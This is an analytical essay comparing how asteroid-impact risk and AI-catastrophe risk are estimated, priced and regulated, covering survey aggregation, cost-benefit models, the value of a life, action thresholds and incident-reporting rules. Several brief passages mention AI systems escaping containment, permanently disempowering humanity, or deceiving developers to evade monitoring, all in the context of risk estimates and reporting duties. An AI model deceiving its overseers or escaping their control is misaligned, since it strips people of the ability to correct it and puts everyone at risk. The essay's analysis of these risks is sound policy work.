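Bates summarized the simulations with the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Converted back to a probability, this gave the headline figure of 1.6%. The same survey supports very different figures:

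| Method | Risk |
|---|---|
| Average the odds geometrically for each step, then multiply the six results | 18.7% |
| Take the arithmetic mean of the simulated products | 9.7% |
| Take the median of the simulated products | Just under 3% |
| Take the geometric mean of the products' odds | 1.6% |

The highest and lowest figures come from the same kind of average, applied before and after multiplying. Most answers to the individual steps were high, and odds exaggerate differences near 100%. A probability of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, while 90% means only 9 to 1. Very confident answers therefore pulled up the average for each step. Most of the products were small, and very low values pulled their average down. By contrast, when the answers are drawn independently, the arithmetic mean is the same whether taken before or after multiplying, apart from sampling error.

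Expected-value decisions, which weigh each outcome by its probability, require the arithmetic mean. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. About 100 of 1,000 such situations would end in disaster, so the probability is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 1.6%, and an insurer who used it to set premiums would collect only enough to cover about 16 disasters.

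Critics of the essay made this objection to its headline figure, and Bates's own distribution supports them. If 5% of possible worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the total, which is already more than the headline 1.6%. It can be true both that the risk is probably below 3% and that the overall chance of catastrophe is nearly 10%.

The geometric mean is better justified as a way of combining different people's forecasts, because it keeps one high number from dominating the result, but it gives very low numbers a lot of influence. Leaving out the most extreme answers raised Bates's figure from 1.6% to about 7%. It is also unclear whether the simulations represent possible worlds or a mixture of opinions, since most combine one person's pessimism about one step with another's optimism about the next.

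Bates acknowledged that the method breaks down if the answers are correlated. If one respondent gives every step 90% and another gives every step 50%, multiplying each person's answers gives 53% and 1.6%, which average 27%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of only 12%. If the people who worry about one step also tend to worry about the others, even the 9.7% is too low as an average of their views. When asked directly for the total risk, the respondents gave an average of 23.2%.

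Bates cared less about the headline figure than about the distribution, because a low-risk world and a high-risk world call for different policies. This is a good reason to find out which world we live in before making an expensive decision. But a government that has to decide before it knows still needs the arithmetic mean of the distribution.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

The spread in Bates's simulations comes from disagreement about the inputs. The calculation itself can also be wrong, and this matters most when it gives a tiny probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a scientific report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full probability is

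P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Readers think there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, which is a thousand times the report's own estimate and nearly all of the total.

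One chance in a thousand may even be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. Physicists make mistakes too, even when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

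Ord and colleagues' main example is the fear that particle accelerators could destroy Earth. A safety analysis for an American accelerator put the risk from one such scenario below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The accelerator had been running for five years when two other researchers noticed that the analysis had taken Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the observation selection effect. They repaired the argument and still found a very low risk.

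*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a later accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, would create a dangerous black hole. No one can be that sure that an argument is sound. But a low figure can still deserve some trust if several independent arguments support it, because all of them would have to fail. Ord and colleagues credit the collider's safety analysis with taking this approach, though they thought the analysis needed further work.

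A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than estimated, but an estimate of one in a billion leaves hardly any room below it and a great deal above. The same reasoning lowers estimates close to 100%. Ord and colleagues also address the objection that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out.

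The argument applies to asteroids when astronomers rule out a collision. After the Webb telescope's observations of 2024 YR4, the nearest positions that would lead to a lunar impact were 28 standard errors from the estimated position. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of one that large is less than one in 10¹⁷⁰. The real chance of an impact is still very small, but it depends on more ordinary mistakes, such as a software error or a misidentified point of light.

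The correction can also be too small to matter. *NEOMOD 3* implies that about 60 asteroids over 3 kilometers wide exist, so a typical one accounts for about four of the 240 deaths a year in the table. A 10% chance that surveys have missed one would add 0.4 deaths a year, while lowering the threshold to 1 kilometer adds hundreds.

Most published estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe are far too high for the chance of flawed reasoning to dominate the total. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) likewise describes the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster as "very far from tiny". The chance of flawed reasoning matters more for someone who puts the risk at one in a million. If that person sees a 10% chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is at least one in a thousand. To defend the original number, they would need extraordinary confidence in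 a theory of how future AI will behave.

### Losses without a clear limit

The examples so far have had a fixed worst case. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman studies what happens when nobody knows how bad the worst case could be. He starts with a bell curve for the growth of consumption, the goods and services people live on. Bell curves have thin tails, meaning extreme outcomes quickly become so rare that they add almost nothing to an average.

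This is reassuring only if the analyst knows how wide the curve is. An analyst estimating the width from limited data must allow for it being much greater than it looks. Averaging over all the possible widths produces fat tails, in which probability falls much more slowly as outcomes become more extreme. More data make the tails thinner, but they remain fat with any finite amount of data.

Weitzman combined these tails with the common economic assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. If y is the logarithm of future consumption, this value grows as e^(−ηy) as y falls, where η measures aversion to risk. The probability of reaching a given y shrinks only as a power of y. The value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, so people in the model would give up an unlimited amount today for one guaranteed unit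 of consumption in the future. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

The infinity disappears if consumption cannot fall below some minimum. Weitzman derived this minimum from how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. He based this on the value of a statistical life, which is the sum a government will spend to prevent one expected death. With η = 2, a value of 100 times yearly consumption per person gives a minimum of about 1% of present consumption, and a value of 1,000 times gives 0.1%. The lower the minimum, the more the worst outcomes dominate the result, and nobody knows the right value for a whole civilization.

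Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions. In a simplified version, the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to c^k, and α measures aversion to risk. The expected loss of well-being is finite whenever

k + 2 > α

The expected loss is finite with k = 1.5 and α = 2.5 but infinite with k = 1 and α = 3.5. The theorem therefore needs extreme aversion to the worst outcomes as well as fat tails. Such aversion leads to absurd choices. If $10 trillion could deflect a killer asteroid, a society with these preferences would pay it even if the chance of impact were 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much. Nordhaus also noted that the theorem does not include policies. If no policy could prevent the worst outcomes, they might have no effect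 on which policy is best, however much they add to the expected loss.

Weitzman had anticipated part of Nordhaus's objection. Capping the loss makes the total finite, but it may still be enormous and depend on where the analyst put the cap. Nordhaus gives good reason to reject an infinite total, but not to trust a finite one that changes greatly with an arbitrary cap.

An analyst can test a total estimate by including more and more extreme events and checking whether it settles. The total for asteroid deaths does settle, because the toll cannot exceed the world's population and the largest impacts are very rare. *NEOMOD 3* gives about 30 impacts per billion years by asteroids over 5 kilometers wide. If each one killed everybody, they would add an average of about 240 deaths a year, of which asteroids over 10 kilometers wide would account for only about 40. The total does not settle so easily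 if the analyst also counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent.

Weitzman thought that asteroid probabilities were "almost known", thanks to data on orbits and past collisions. He also listed "runaway computer systems" among the possible catastrophes, but nobody has a record of how often those occur at each size. An analyst can cap deaths from AI at the world's population, as with asteroids, but has no measured rates to determine whether AI disasters that kill a billion people are ten times rarer than those that kill 100 million, or only twice as rare.

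### When a total figure is useful

A total is most useful for comparing options that share the same uncertain link. Suppose one telescope survey would find half of the remaining large asteroids and another would find a quarter. If the asteroids they find are similar, the first survey removes twice as much risk whether an impact would kill 100 million people or everyone, because the unknown death toll appears in both estimates and cancels out.

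Uncertainty from the least-known link in each estimate does not cancel out when someone compares asteroid risk with AI risk. Suppose the estimate for one risk is uncertain by a factor of 32 and the other by a factor of 100, with independent errors. If the first estimate is twice as high, the chance that the first risk is actually greater is only about 58%. If it is 100 times as high, the chance is about 91%. A ranking based on such totals is therefore weak evidence of which risk is greater unless the gap is very large.

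An average also doesn't distinguish frequent local disasters from rare global ones, which is why Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve. A city planning for evacuation and a government planning to store food need to know about different parts of the distribution.

Breaking a total into its parts helps researchers decide what to study. In the example with factors of 2 and 30, the impact rate accounts for 4% of the variance on the logarithmic scale, and the death toll accounts for the rest. Research on food supplies after an impact would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the total far more than another count would, although the count would still help astronomers find asteroids that need deflecting.

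For AI, Bates compared the simulations with a risk below 3% to those above 35% and concluded that the most useful question was whether people could contain a misbehaving system. The average estimate of the chance that such a system would permanently disempower humanity was 57% among all respondents and 76% among self-described experts. This step explained almost all of the difference between the two groups' totals. Both groups largely agreed that safe AI would be hard to build, so more research on that question alone might do little to narrow the gap.

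## What cost-benefit analysis says about spending on each risk

Besides an estimate of the risk, a government deciding how much to spend on reducing it needs to know how much the spending would lower the risk and how much a life is worth. American agencies usually set the value of a statistical life (VSL) at about $10 million. A safety rule that spares each of ten million people a one-in-a-million risk of death prevents ten expected deaths, so it is worth up to $100 million, or $10 per person.

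Economists have applied this method to AI and to asteroids. Their answers depend heavily on how many people they assume a catastrophe would kill.

### Jones's estimate for AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic. The disease had a death rate of about 0.3%, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP as people stayed at home. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous, so Jones reasons that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person.

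Jones's model has a single extinction risk at the end of a period of T years. If people spend x on reducing it, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk if they spend nothing, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. People divide their income between consumption and safety. They stop adding to safety when another dollar would bring them as much well-being if they consumed it. At that point

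s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their yearly consumption. An average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so valuing a life at $10 million makes v about 180. With cautious values for the other two factors, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

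The full calculation gives much more. In the baseline, the extinction risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones changes one input at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
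| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Spending can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

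The model assumes that a catastrophe kills everyone. People in it care only about their own survival, so the best level of spending depends on each person's chance of dying. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity gives each person a 0.1% chance of dying, and Jones finds that a 0.1% risk justifies no spending. If we leave out the harm to survivors, changing the death toll from everyone to 800 million people therefore reduces the best level of spending from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

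The baseline result fails a simple check even for extinction. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person 1.58 years' income and, in the model, lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values the life at stake, after discounting, at about 120 years of consumption, so the benefit is 0.0033 × 120, or 0.4 years' income, about a quarter of the cost.

The cause is a mismatch of units in this March 2025 version of the paper. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, so it overvalues lives by a factor of ten. With matching units, each level of risk justifies only the spending that Jones's calculation gives for a tenth of that risk. Spending is then worthwhile only if the extinction risk exceeds about 2.4%, so a 1% risk justifies none. A 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%.

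Large sums can therefore still be worthwhile for people who accept the AI Impacts survey's medians of 5% and 10%, although the survey did not ask about a single decade. But the correction undermines Jones's claim, repeated in the abstract of the published chapter, that a 1% risk is enough to justify such spending. At a 1% risk, people who also valued one future generation would spend about 2.7% of GDP.

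### Chevalier's test on asteroids

In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) asks whether governments behave as Jones's method recommends. Asteroids make a good test because they too could threaten everyone, and governments have already spent money addressing the danger. Chevalier calculates the value that this spending implies for an American life.

The calculation uses two yearly probabilities, 1 in 20,000 for an impact that causes mass casualties locally and 1 in 700,000 for one that causes the "possible collapse of civilization". The United States covers about 2% of Earth's surface, so Chevalier counts 2% of the local impacts and all of the larger ones:

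1/700,000 + 0.02 × 1/20,000 ≈ 2.4 in a million per year

Chevalier guesses that American planetary defense has halved this risk, at a cost generously estimated at $3 billion. Over ten years, that removes a risk of 12 in a million, which across 340 million Americans saves about 4,100 expected lives at roughly $0.75 million each. Jones's benchmark is $7.5 million per life, because a typical American with 40 years left to live would have 30 left when the risk arrives. Chevalier concludes that the United States probably spends too little by this standard.

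This conclusion depends on an unstated death toll. Multiplying by the whole population assumes that every American dies in a "possible collapse", and also when an asteroid destroys a single American city. If the city-sized impact killed 500,000 people, the spending would prevent only 2.5 expected deaths from such impacts over the decade, whereas Chevalier's method gives 1,700. At that death toll, leaving those impacts out of the calculation has little effect.

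For the larger impacts, let f be the share of Americans who die:

- Halving a risk of 1 in 700,000 removes 1 in 1.4 million per year, or 7.1 in a million over ten years.
- Multiplying by 340 million people gives 2,430 × f expected lives saved.
- Dividing $3 billion by that number gives a cost of $1.24 million ÷ f per life.

| Share of Americans who die | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Compared with $7.5 million |
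|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,430 | $1.2 million | Spending is too low |
| 25% | 610 | $4.9 million | Spending is too low |
| 10% | 240 | $12 million | Spending is too high |

The cost-benefit verdict changes when f is about 16%, and nobody knows whether f is above or below that. Popular Science's *Yes, a killer asteroid could hit Earth* reports that asteroids about 1 kilometer wide hit every 700,000 years with an energy of 100,000 megatons. In PAIR's curve for global effects, the nominal share of humanity affected at that energy is zero, and the maximum is between 10% and 20%. Larger, rarer impacts would do more harm, but they make up a minority of the class.

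Correcting the 1-in-700,000 figure for past discoveries matters just as much. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023), surveys have found about 95% of asteroids over 1 kilometer wide, none of which is a current threat. That leaves a risk from such asteroids of about 1 in 14 million per year. If the $3 billion had halved only this remaining risk, the cost would be about $25 million per life saved, even assuming that an impact would kill everyone.

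Chevalier counts ten years of benefits, but astronomers can often follow a large asteroid's orbit for a century or more. Counting 100 years would divide the cost per life by ten, ignoring discounting and the expense of keeping the program running.

The calculation also leaves out foreigners and future generations. If a collapse killed a tenth of the world's eight billion people, the same $3 billion would save about 5,700 expected lives, at roughly $525,000 each. So the United States can be spending too little from a global point of view even if it is spending too much from an American one.

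### The price of a life

Governments often pay far less than $10 million to save a life. Boslough cites migrant rescues in the Mediterranean, which saved 100,000 people in 2014 on a budget of about $120 million, or roughly $1,200 each. The European Union then reduced the funding. In rich countries, official values of several million dollars per life apply mainly to dangers that people do not choose, such as unsafe food or transport.

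Analysts also disagree about the monetary cost of human extinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* puts it at $487 trillion to $600 trillion, using either $50,000 per life or the total wealth of the world. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each gives $80,000 trillion, more than 130 times the higher figure.

Adding up individual lives may be the wrong way to value the human race, which Boslough notes is arguably worth more to itself than the sum of its members, perhaps infinitely more. But an infinite value would justify any expense, as in Weitzman's theorem. Boslough doubts that it is worth breaking the economy to prevent something that almost certainly won't happen in the foreseeable future. For smaller disasters, Boslough prefers to count expected deaths without assigning them a dollar value.

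### How much more to spend on asteroids

Boslough's figures imply that the returns on asteroid surveys fall over time. The search for the largest asteroids has already removed nearly all of the roughly 3,000 expected deaths a year. Later surveys can prevent at most the remaining 100, and must find far more objects to do so. If each life is valued at $10 million, removing the remaining risk would be worth at most $1 billion a year.

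The philosopher Joel Marks argues in *The Worst Case* (2022) that this approach leads to complacency, and that planetary defense planners give too much weight to the low probability of a very large impact and too little to its consequences. A 10-kilometer object might not be visible until it was about as close to the sun as Jupiter is, and it could then reach Earth in less than a year. Building a mission to stop it would take much longer. Marks therefore wants the means of interception ready in advance, including nuclear explosives, the only mature technology for an object of that size.

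To show that such a defense is affordable, Marks cites a calculation by Jason Matheny. Matheny assumed a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by impact over the next century, a world population of 10 billion, and a defense system costing $20 billion. If humanity would otherwise last another 1,000 years, the cost is only $4,000 per year of life saved, while American health programs commonly value a year of life at $100,000. The figure of $4,000 implies that the system would halve the risk:

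$20 billion ÷ (10 billion people × 1,000 years × 0.000001 × ½) = $4,000

Nearly all of those years belong to people who have not been born. If the calculation covers only people alive at the time of the impact, with 40 years left on average, the cost rises to $100,000 per year of life, which equals the benchmark. If the impact killed only a tenth of them, the cost would be $1 million per year of life. Marks adds that even a trillion dollars would be worth spending, but on Matheny's assumptions that would cost $200,000 per year of life, twice the benchmark. Spending that much would meet the benchmark only if humanity could expect to last more than 2,000 years.

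Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They think governments should not base the case for this spending on longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the far future. Longtermism would justify reducing the risk of extinction even if that required extreme sacrifices from the present generation, and democratic governments cannot adopt such a policy. The cost-benefit argument is stronger for dangers with high probabilities than for asteroids, where surveys have already ruled out most of the risk.

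### Budgets and free-riding

Actual budgets do not follow any of these calculations. In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters wide by 2020 but provided no money to do it (Dreier 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*). Spending later rose from $3.3 million to $137.8 million a year over 15 years, although Dreier notes that the basic arguments for it had not changed.

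Most of NASA's planetary defense budget now goes to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will search for asteroids by their heat. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $304 million for planetary defense, including $266 million for the telescope, and planned for the total to fall to $81 million two years later. *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026) reports that Congress raised the telescope's share to $300 million. For the following year, a congressional committee proposed $284 million, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026).

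A country that pays for planetary defense protects everyone else too, so other countries can benefit without contributing. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if the remaining risk is 100 deaths a year worldwide, about four would be American. Valuing each life at $10 million, a purely self-interested United States would spend no more than about $40 million a year. Its planetary defense budget is several times that, but the world as a whole could justify spending up to $1 billion a year.

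Chevalier estimates that the European Union spends about half as much per person on asteroid defense as the United States, and that most other countries spend almost nothing. Public opposition does not explain the low spending, at least in America. In a 2023 survey, 60% of adults there said asteroid defense should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9% thought NASA should not work on it.

Free-riding could be worse for AI than for asteroids, because a country that develops AI recklessly can profit while increasing the danger for everyone. Spending nothing on asteroid defense does not make an impact more likely. If the United States slowed its own AI companies, others might speed up to take their customers. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, though all would be safer if they all slowed down. A tax on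 AI chips could pay for safety research, but it would not stop companies in countries without the tax from racing.

### Whether the money would work

Engineers have tested a way to deflect asteroids. In 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 151-meter asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. ESA's Hera spacecraft arrived in November 2026 to examine the result. Its first images show that the collision flattened one face of Dimorphos with a crater as wide as the asteroid, while other areas look unchanged.

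DART showed that a spacecraft can change the path of Dimorphos, an asteroid large enough to destroy a city. An asteroid 1 kilometer wide has about 290 times the volume, so deflecting one would take many such collisions, a much earlier start or a nuclear explosive. Engineers can calculate the push needed but are less sure how an asteroid's surface would respond.

AI has no proven remedy of this kind. Researchers can test whether a safety method makes a model behave better, but not how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Jones's simulations therefore let the share of risk that spending can remove range from 0% to 100%. Chevalier expects that a national space agency with several years' warning will eventually be able to deflect an asteroid almost every time, but sees no equally well-defined way to reduce AI risk.

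*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) does not put a price on the catastrophe, so it requires neither a value of a statistical life nor a death toll. In its model, an AI company divides its computing power among developing stronger models, safety research and serving customers. A regulator minimizes the probability that people permanently lose control of AI, subject to a limit on the services that customers give up.

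In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if development continues at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers it to 51%, but customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months of rapid progress. If the starting risk is 25%, the same policy lowers it to 14%. Gan took the starting risks from people's judgments and had to assume how quickly safety research reduces the danger. The regulator has to decide how much customers should give up, and without a value for the harm avoided, the model cannot show whether 11.5% is too much or too little.

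## Rules for acting when consequences cannot be estimated well

Like Gan's regulator, governments have to decide how much to give up for safety even when estimates of the harm from a catastrophe are largely guesswork. Baum recommends humility in risk analysis and erring on the side of caution in policy. This advice is vague, since almost anyone can present a favored policy as the cautious one. Some more specific rules need only a rough estimate of the total harm, or none, but each has its own drawback.

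### Triggers agreed in advance

Governments can agree what will prompt action before a threat appears. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), a forum of space agencies, worked with the International Asteroid Warning Network to do this for asteroids. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) has three triggers:

| Action | Chance of impact | Size | Time until impact |
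|---|---|---|---|
| International warning | Over 1% | Over 10 m | No limit |
| Preparations on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |
| Planning of space missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |

Astronomers can estimate all three quantities soon after a discovery, and none of them is a death toll, so nobody has to argue about harvests or export bans while an asteroid is approaching. The specialists judged the harm once, when they chose the sizes. They set the limit for preparations on the ground as low as 20 meters because the Chelyabinsk object, about 18 meters wide, had surprised them. They chose 1% for warnings as a compromise between alarming people needlessly and warning them too late.

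2024 YR4 was the first asteroid to trigger the international warning. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs notified all member states, according to Global Challenges Foundation's *Near-Earth asteroids*. The probability of impact never came close to 10%, the threshold at which preparations on the ground should begin.

A low trigger produces false alarms, since about 99 of every 100 asteroids that reach a 1% chance of impact will miss. Objects over 10 meters wide hit Earth once every 2 to 30 years, depending on the estimate. If telescopes found all of them far enough ahead, up to 100 would reach the trigger for each one that hit, which would mean about 3 to 50 warnings a year. SMPAG sees some value in each alert as a sign that the warning network is working, but governments would probably start ignoring the alerts long before they had received 50.

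Each trigger also uses the same probability threshold for large and small asteroids. A 10-meter object with a 1.1% chance of impact calls for an international warning, while a 5-kilometer object with a 0.9% chance does not, although it could kill billions of people. Specialists would be very unlikely to ignore the larger asteroid, and the Torino scale would rank it far higher than the smaller one. Still, a rule simple enough for many countries to agree on in advance will have gaps like this.

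The American goal of finding 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 meters wide is another rule that can be followed without an estimate of deaths. It gives astronomers a clear target and lets Congress check their progress. But it does not show how much the search is worth or why it should stop at 90%. By Nugent and colleagues' figures, the remaining 10% would be about 2,300 objects, and one of them would hit Earth about every 110,000 years.

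### What AI thresholds measure

Thresholds for AI vary more because people haven't agreed on what to measure. The simplest ones use the computing power used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while California's law starts at 10²⁶. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes 10²⁵ and would cover only companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Regulators can check such figures fairly easily. But while the damage an 80-meter asteroid can do stays the same, the right AI threshold could change every year because, as Anthropic notes, developers may come to need less computing power to train a dangerous model.

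Companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds based on capabilities, such as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds for cyberattacks. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies define their own risk tiers and decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. This lets the people who know a model best choose suitable tests, but the same company then sets the threshold, runs the tests and interprets the results. By contrast, three separate centers calculated the impact probability of the asteroid 2024 YR4, and none had a commercial interest in the result.

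American state laws leave these choices to companies too. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the laws in California, New York and Illinois all focus on making companies adopt and publish safety frameworks. In 2024, California's legislature tried to go further with a bill to prevent catastrophic harms, but the governor vetoed it. A California State Assembly analysis describes the law that followed as "much narrower", with a "very light-touch approach".

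The closest equivalent to an asteroid warning may be a duty to report incidents before anyone is hurt. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress on July 23, 2026, would create national rules for the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the bill defines a critical safety incident in four ways, three of which require no harm, and would give companies 72 hours to report one. Anthropic's framework would also count the theft of a model, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk, and sets a reporting deadline of 15 days.

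In June 2026 the US Commerce Department reportedly ordered Anthropic to restrict two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a cybersecurity concern, although there was no agreed trigger for such an order. Anthropic suspended access for all users. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported giving the government such powers but thought this concern was vague and based on a misunderstanding. The department removed its restrictions on June 30. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the government's approach volatile and argues that it undermines safety efforts worldwide. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) says the United States can now stop a model from spreading but has not settled who should decide or "what evidence should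 trigger intervention".

### Limits on the cautious side of the unknown

A trigger works best when people know roughly where danger begins, but they do not know this for asteroids with global effects. Baum therefore adapts an approach from environmental research. Scientists who study climate change and similar problems cannot say exactly where the worst damage starts, so they propose "planetary boundaries" at the safe end of the uncertain range. Baum similarly sets policy boundaries for asteroids at diameters of 100 meters for global environmental effects and 1 meter for inadvertent nuclear war.

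The first boundary is very cautious. A typical 100-meter asteroid would hit with about 60 Mt of energy, less than a six-hundredth of the energy at which global effects begin in PAIR. If dust increases in proportion to the asteroid's volume, the impact would raise at most about a million tons, or 1% of the smallest amount Dai and Timmermann simulated. The 50 Mt Soviet bomb of 1961 did not darken the world's skies, although an airburst raises much less dust than a ground impact. An impact this size could probably have global consequences only through its effects on people, for instance by destroying a port or factories the world economy depends on.

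Lowering the search goal from objects over 140 meters wide to objects over 100 meters would not be prohibitively expensive. By the Palermo scale's formula, impacts by objects over 100 meters are about 2.2 times as frequent as impacts by objects over 140 meters. Telescopes would therefore have to find roughly twice as many objects as under the present goal, including fainter ones.

The 1-meter boundary cannot guide a search, because a survey could never finish cataloging objects that small. Extended to that size, the same formula gives about 70 impacts a year, and nearly all of these objects are too faint for telescopes to see until just before they arrive. Each would release about as much energy as 60 tons of TNT, high in the air.

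The limit makes more sense as a rule for military communication. The danger is that commanders will mistake an asteroid explosion for an attack, and they can avoid that mistake without years of tracking data on the object. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute recommends that planetary defense programs teach military and political leaders about asteroid explosions and warn them of incoming objects. Governments could also share satellite data on fireballs, even small ones, within minutes. The cost would be modest, though military agencies may be reluctant to reveal what their sensors can detect.

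Baum argues that greater uncertainty about the human consequences calls for more aggressive efforts to reduce the risk. One objection is that the uncertainty goes both ways. The true threshold may be 3 kilometers, as Boslough's dissent suggested, in which case surveys have already removed the danger. The usual answer is that an unnecessary survey only wastes some money, while a missed asteroid could kill hundreds of millions of people. This argument is persuasive when precautions are cheap. It is much weaker for a precaution that costs as much as the harm it might prevent, and an analyst who lowers the threshold each time someone imagines a new danger will end up justifying unlimited spending, as in Weitzman's analysis.

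The 50-death threshold in California's AI law is something like a policy boundary, because it is far below any level that would threaten civilization. But deaths can be counted only after a disaster, whereas engineers can estimate an asteroid's diameter before it hits. A boundary usable in advance would have to be based on computing power or test results, and nobody knows how either relates to a catastrophe.

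### Finding out before acting

Caution can also mean learning more before spending heavily. Decision analysts call the benefit the value of information, which is the expected loss from the best choice now minus the expected loss from choosing once the answer is known.

Suppose an asteroid has a 3% chance of hitting a city, an impact would cost $100 billion, and a deflection mission that always works costs $2 billion.

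- Launching now costs $2 billion.
- Never launching has an expected cost of 0.03 × $100 billion, or $3 billion.
- Observing first, and launching only if the asteroid will hit, has an expected cost of 0.03 × $2 billion, or $60 million.

Observations that settle the question are therefore worth up to $1.94 billion, almost the price of the mission.

Waiting has a cost if it leaves too little time to act. Let w be the chance that the delay makes deflection impossible. The expected cost of waiting, in billions of dollars, is then

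0.03 × [100w + 2(1 − w)]

This stays below $2 billion until w reaches about 66%, so waiting is the better choice even with a considerable chance of being too late. That chance is small for most asteroids, because astronomers can calculate their orbits decades ahead. SMPAG's 50-year limit for mission planning allows time to send a spacecraft to study the asteroid first, perhaps leaving a radio transponder on it for more precise tracking. Marks's comets are the exception, because they might arrive less than a year after discovery.

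With AI, the information is worse and delay is more dangerous. Suppose the same numbers apply to a new model, but the test detects only half of dangerous models and gives no false alarms. Waiting for the result is then worthwhile only if w is below about 32%. Companies also keep building more capable systems while researchers test the current ones, whereas an asteroid stays the same while astronomers study it.

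For this reason, some people want to slow AI development to gain time to learn. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer and that companies had to slow down so risk prevention could keep up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks even a one- or two-year slowdown would not be enough to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence. If that is right, a short pause would allow some safety research but would not give researchers enough time to solve this problem.

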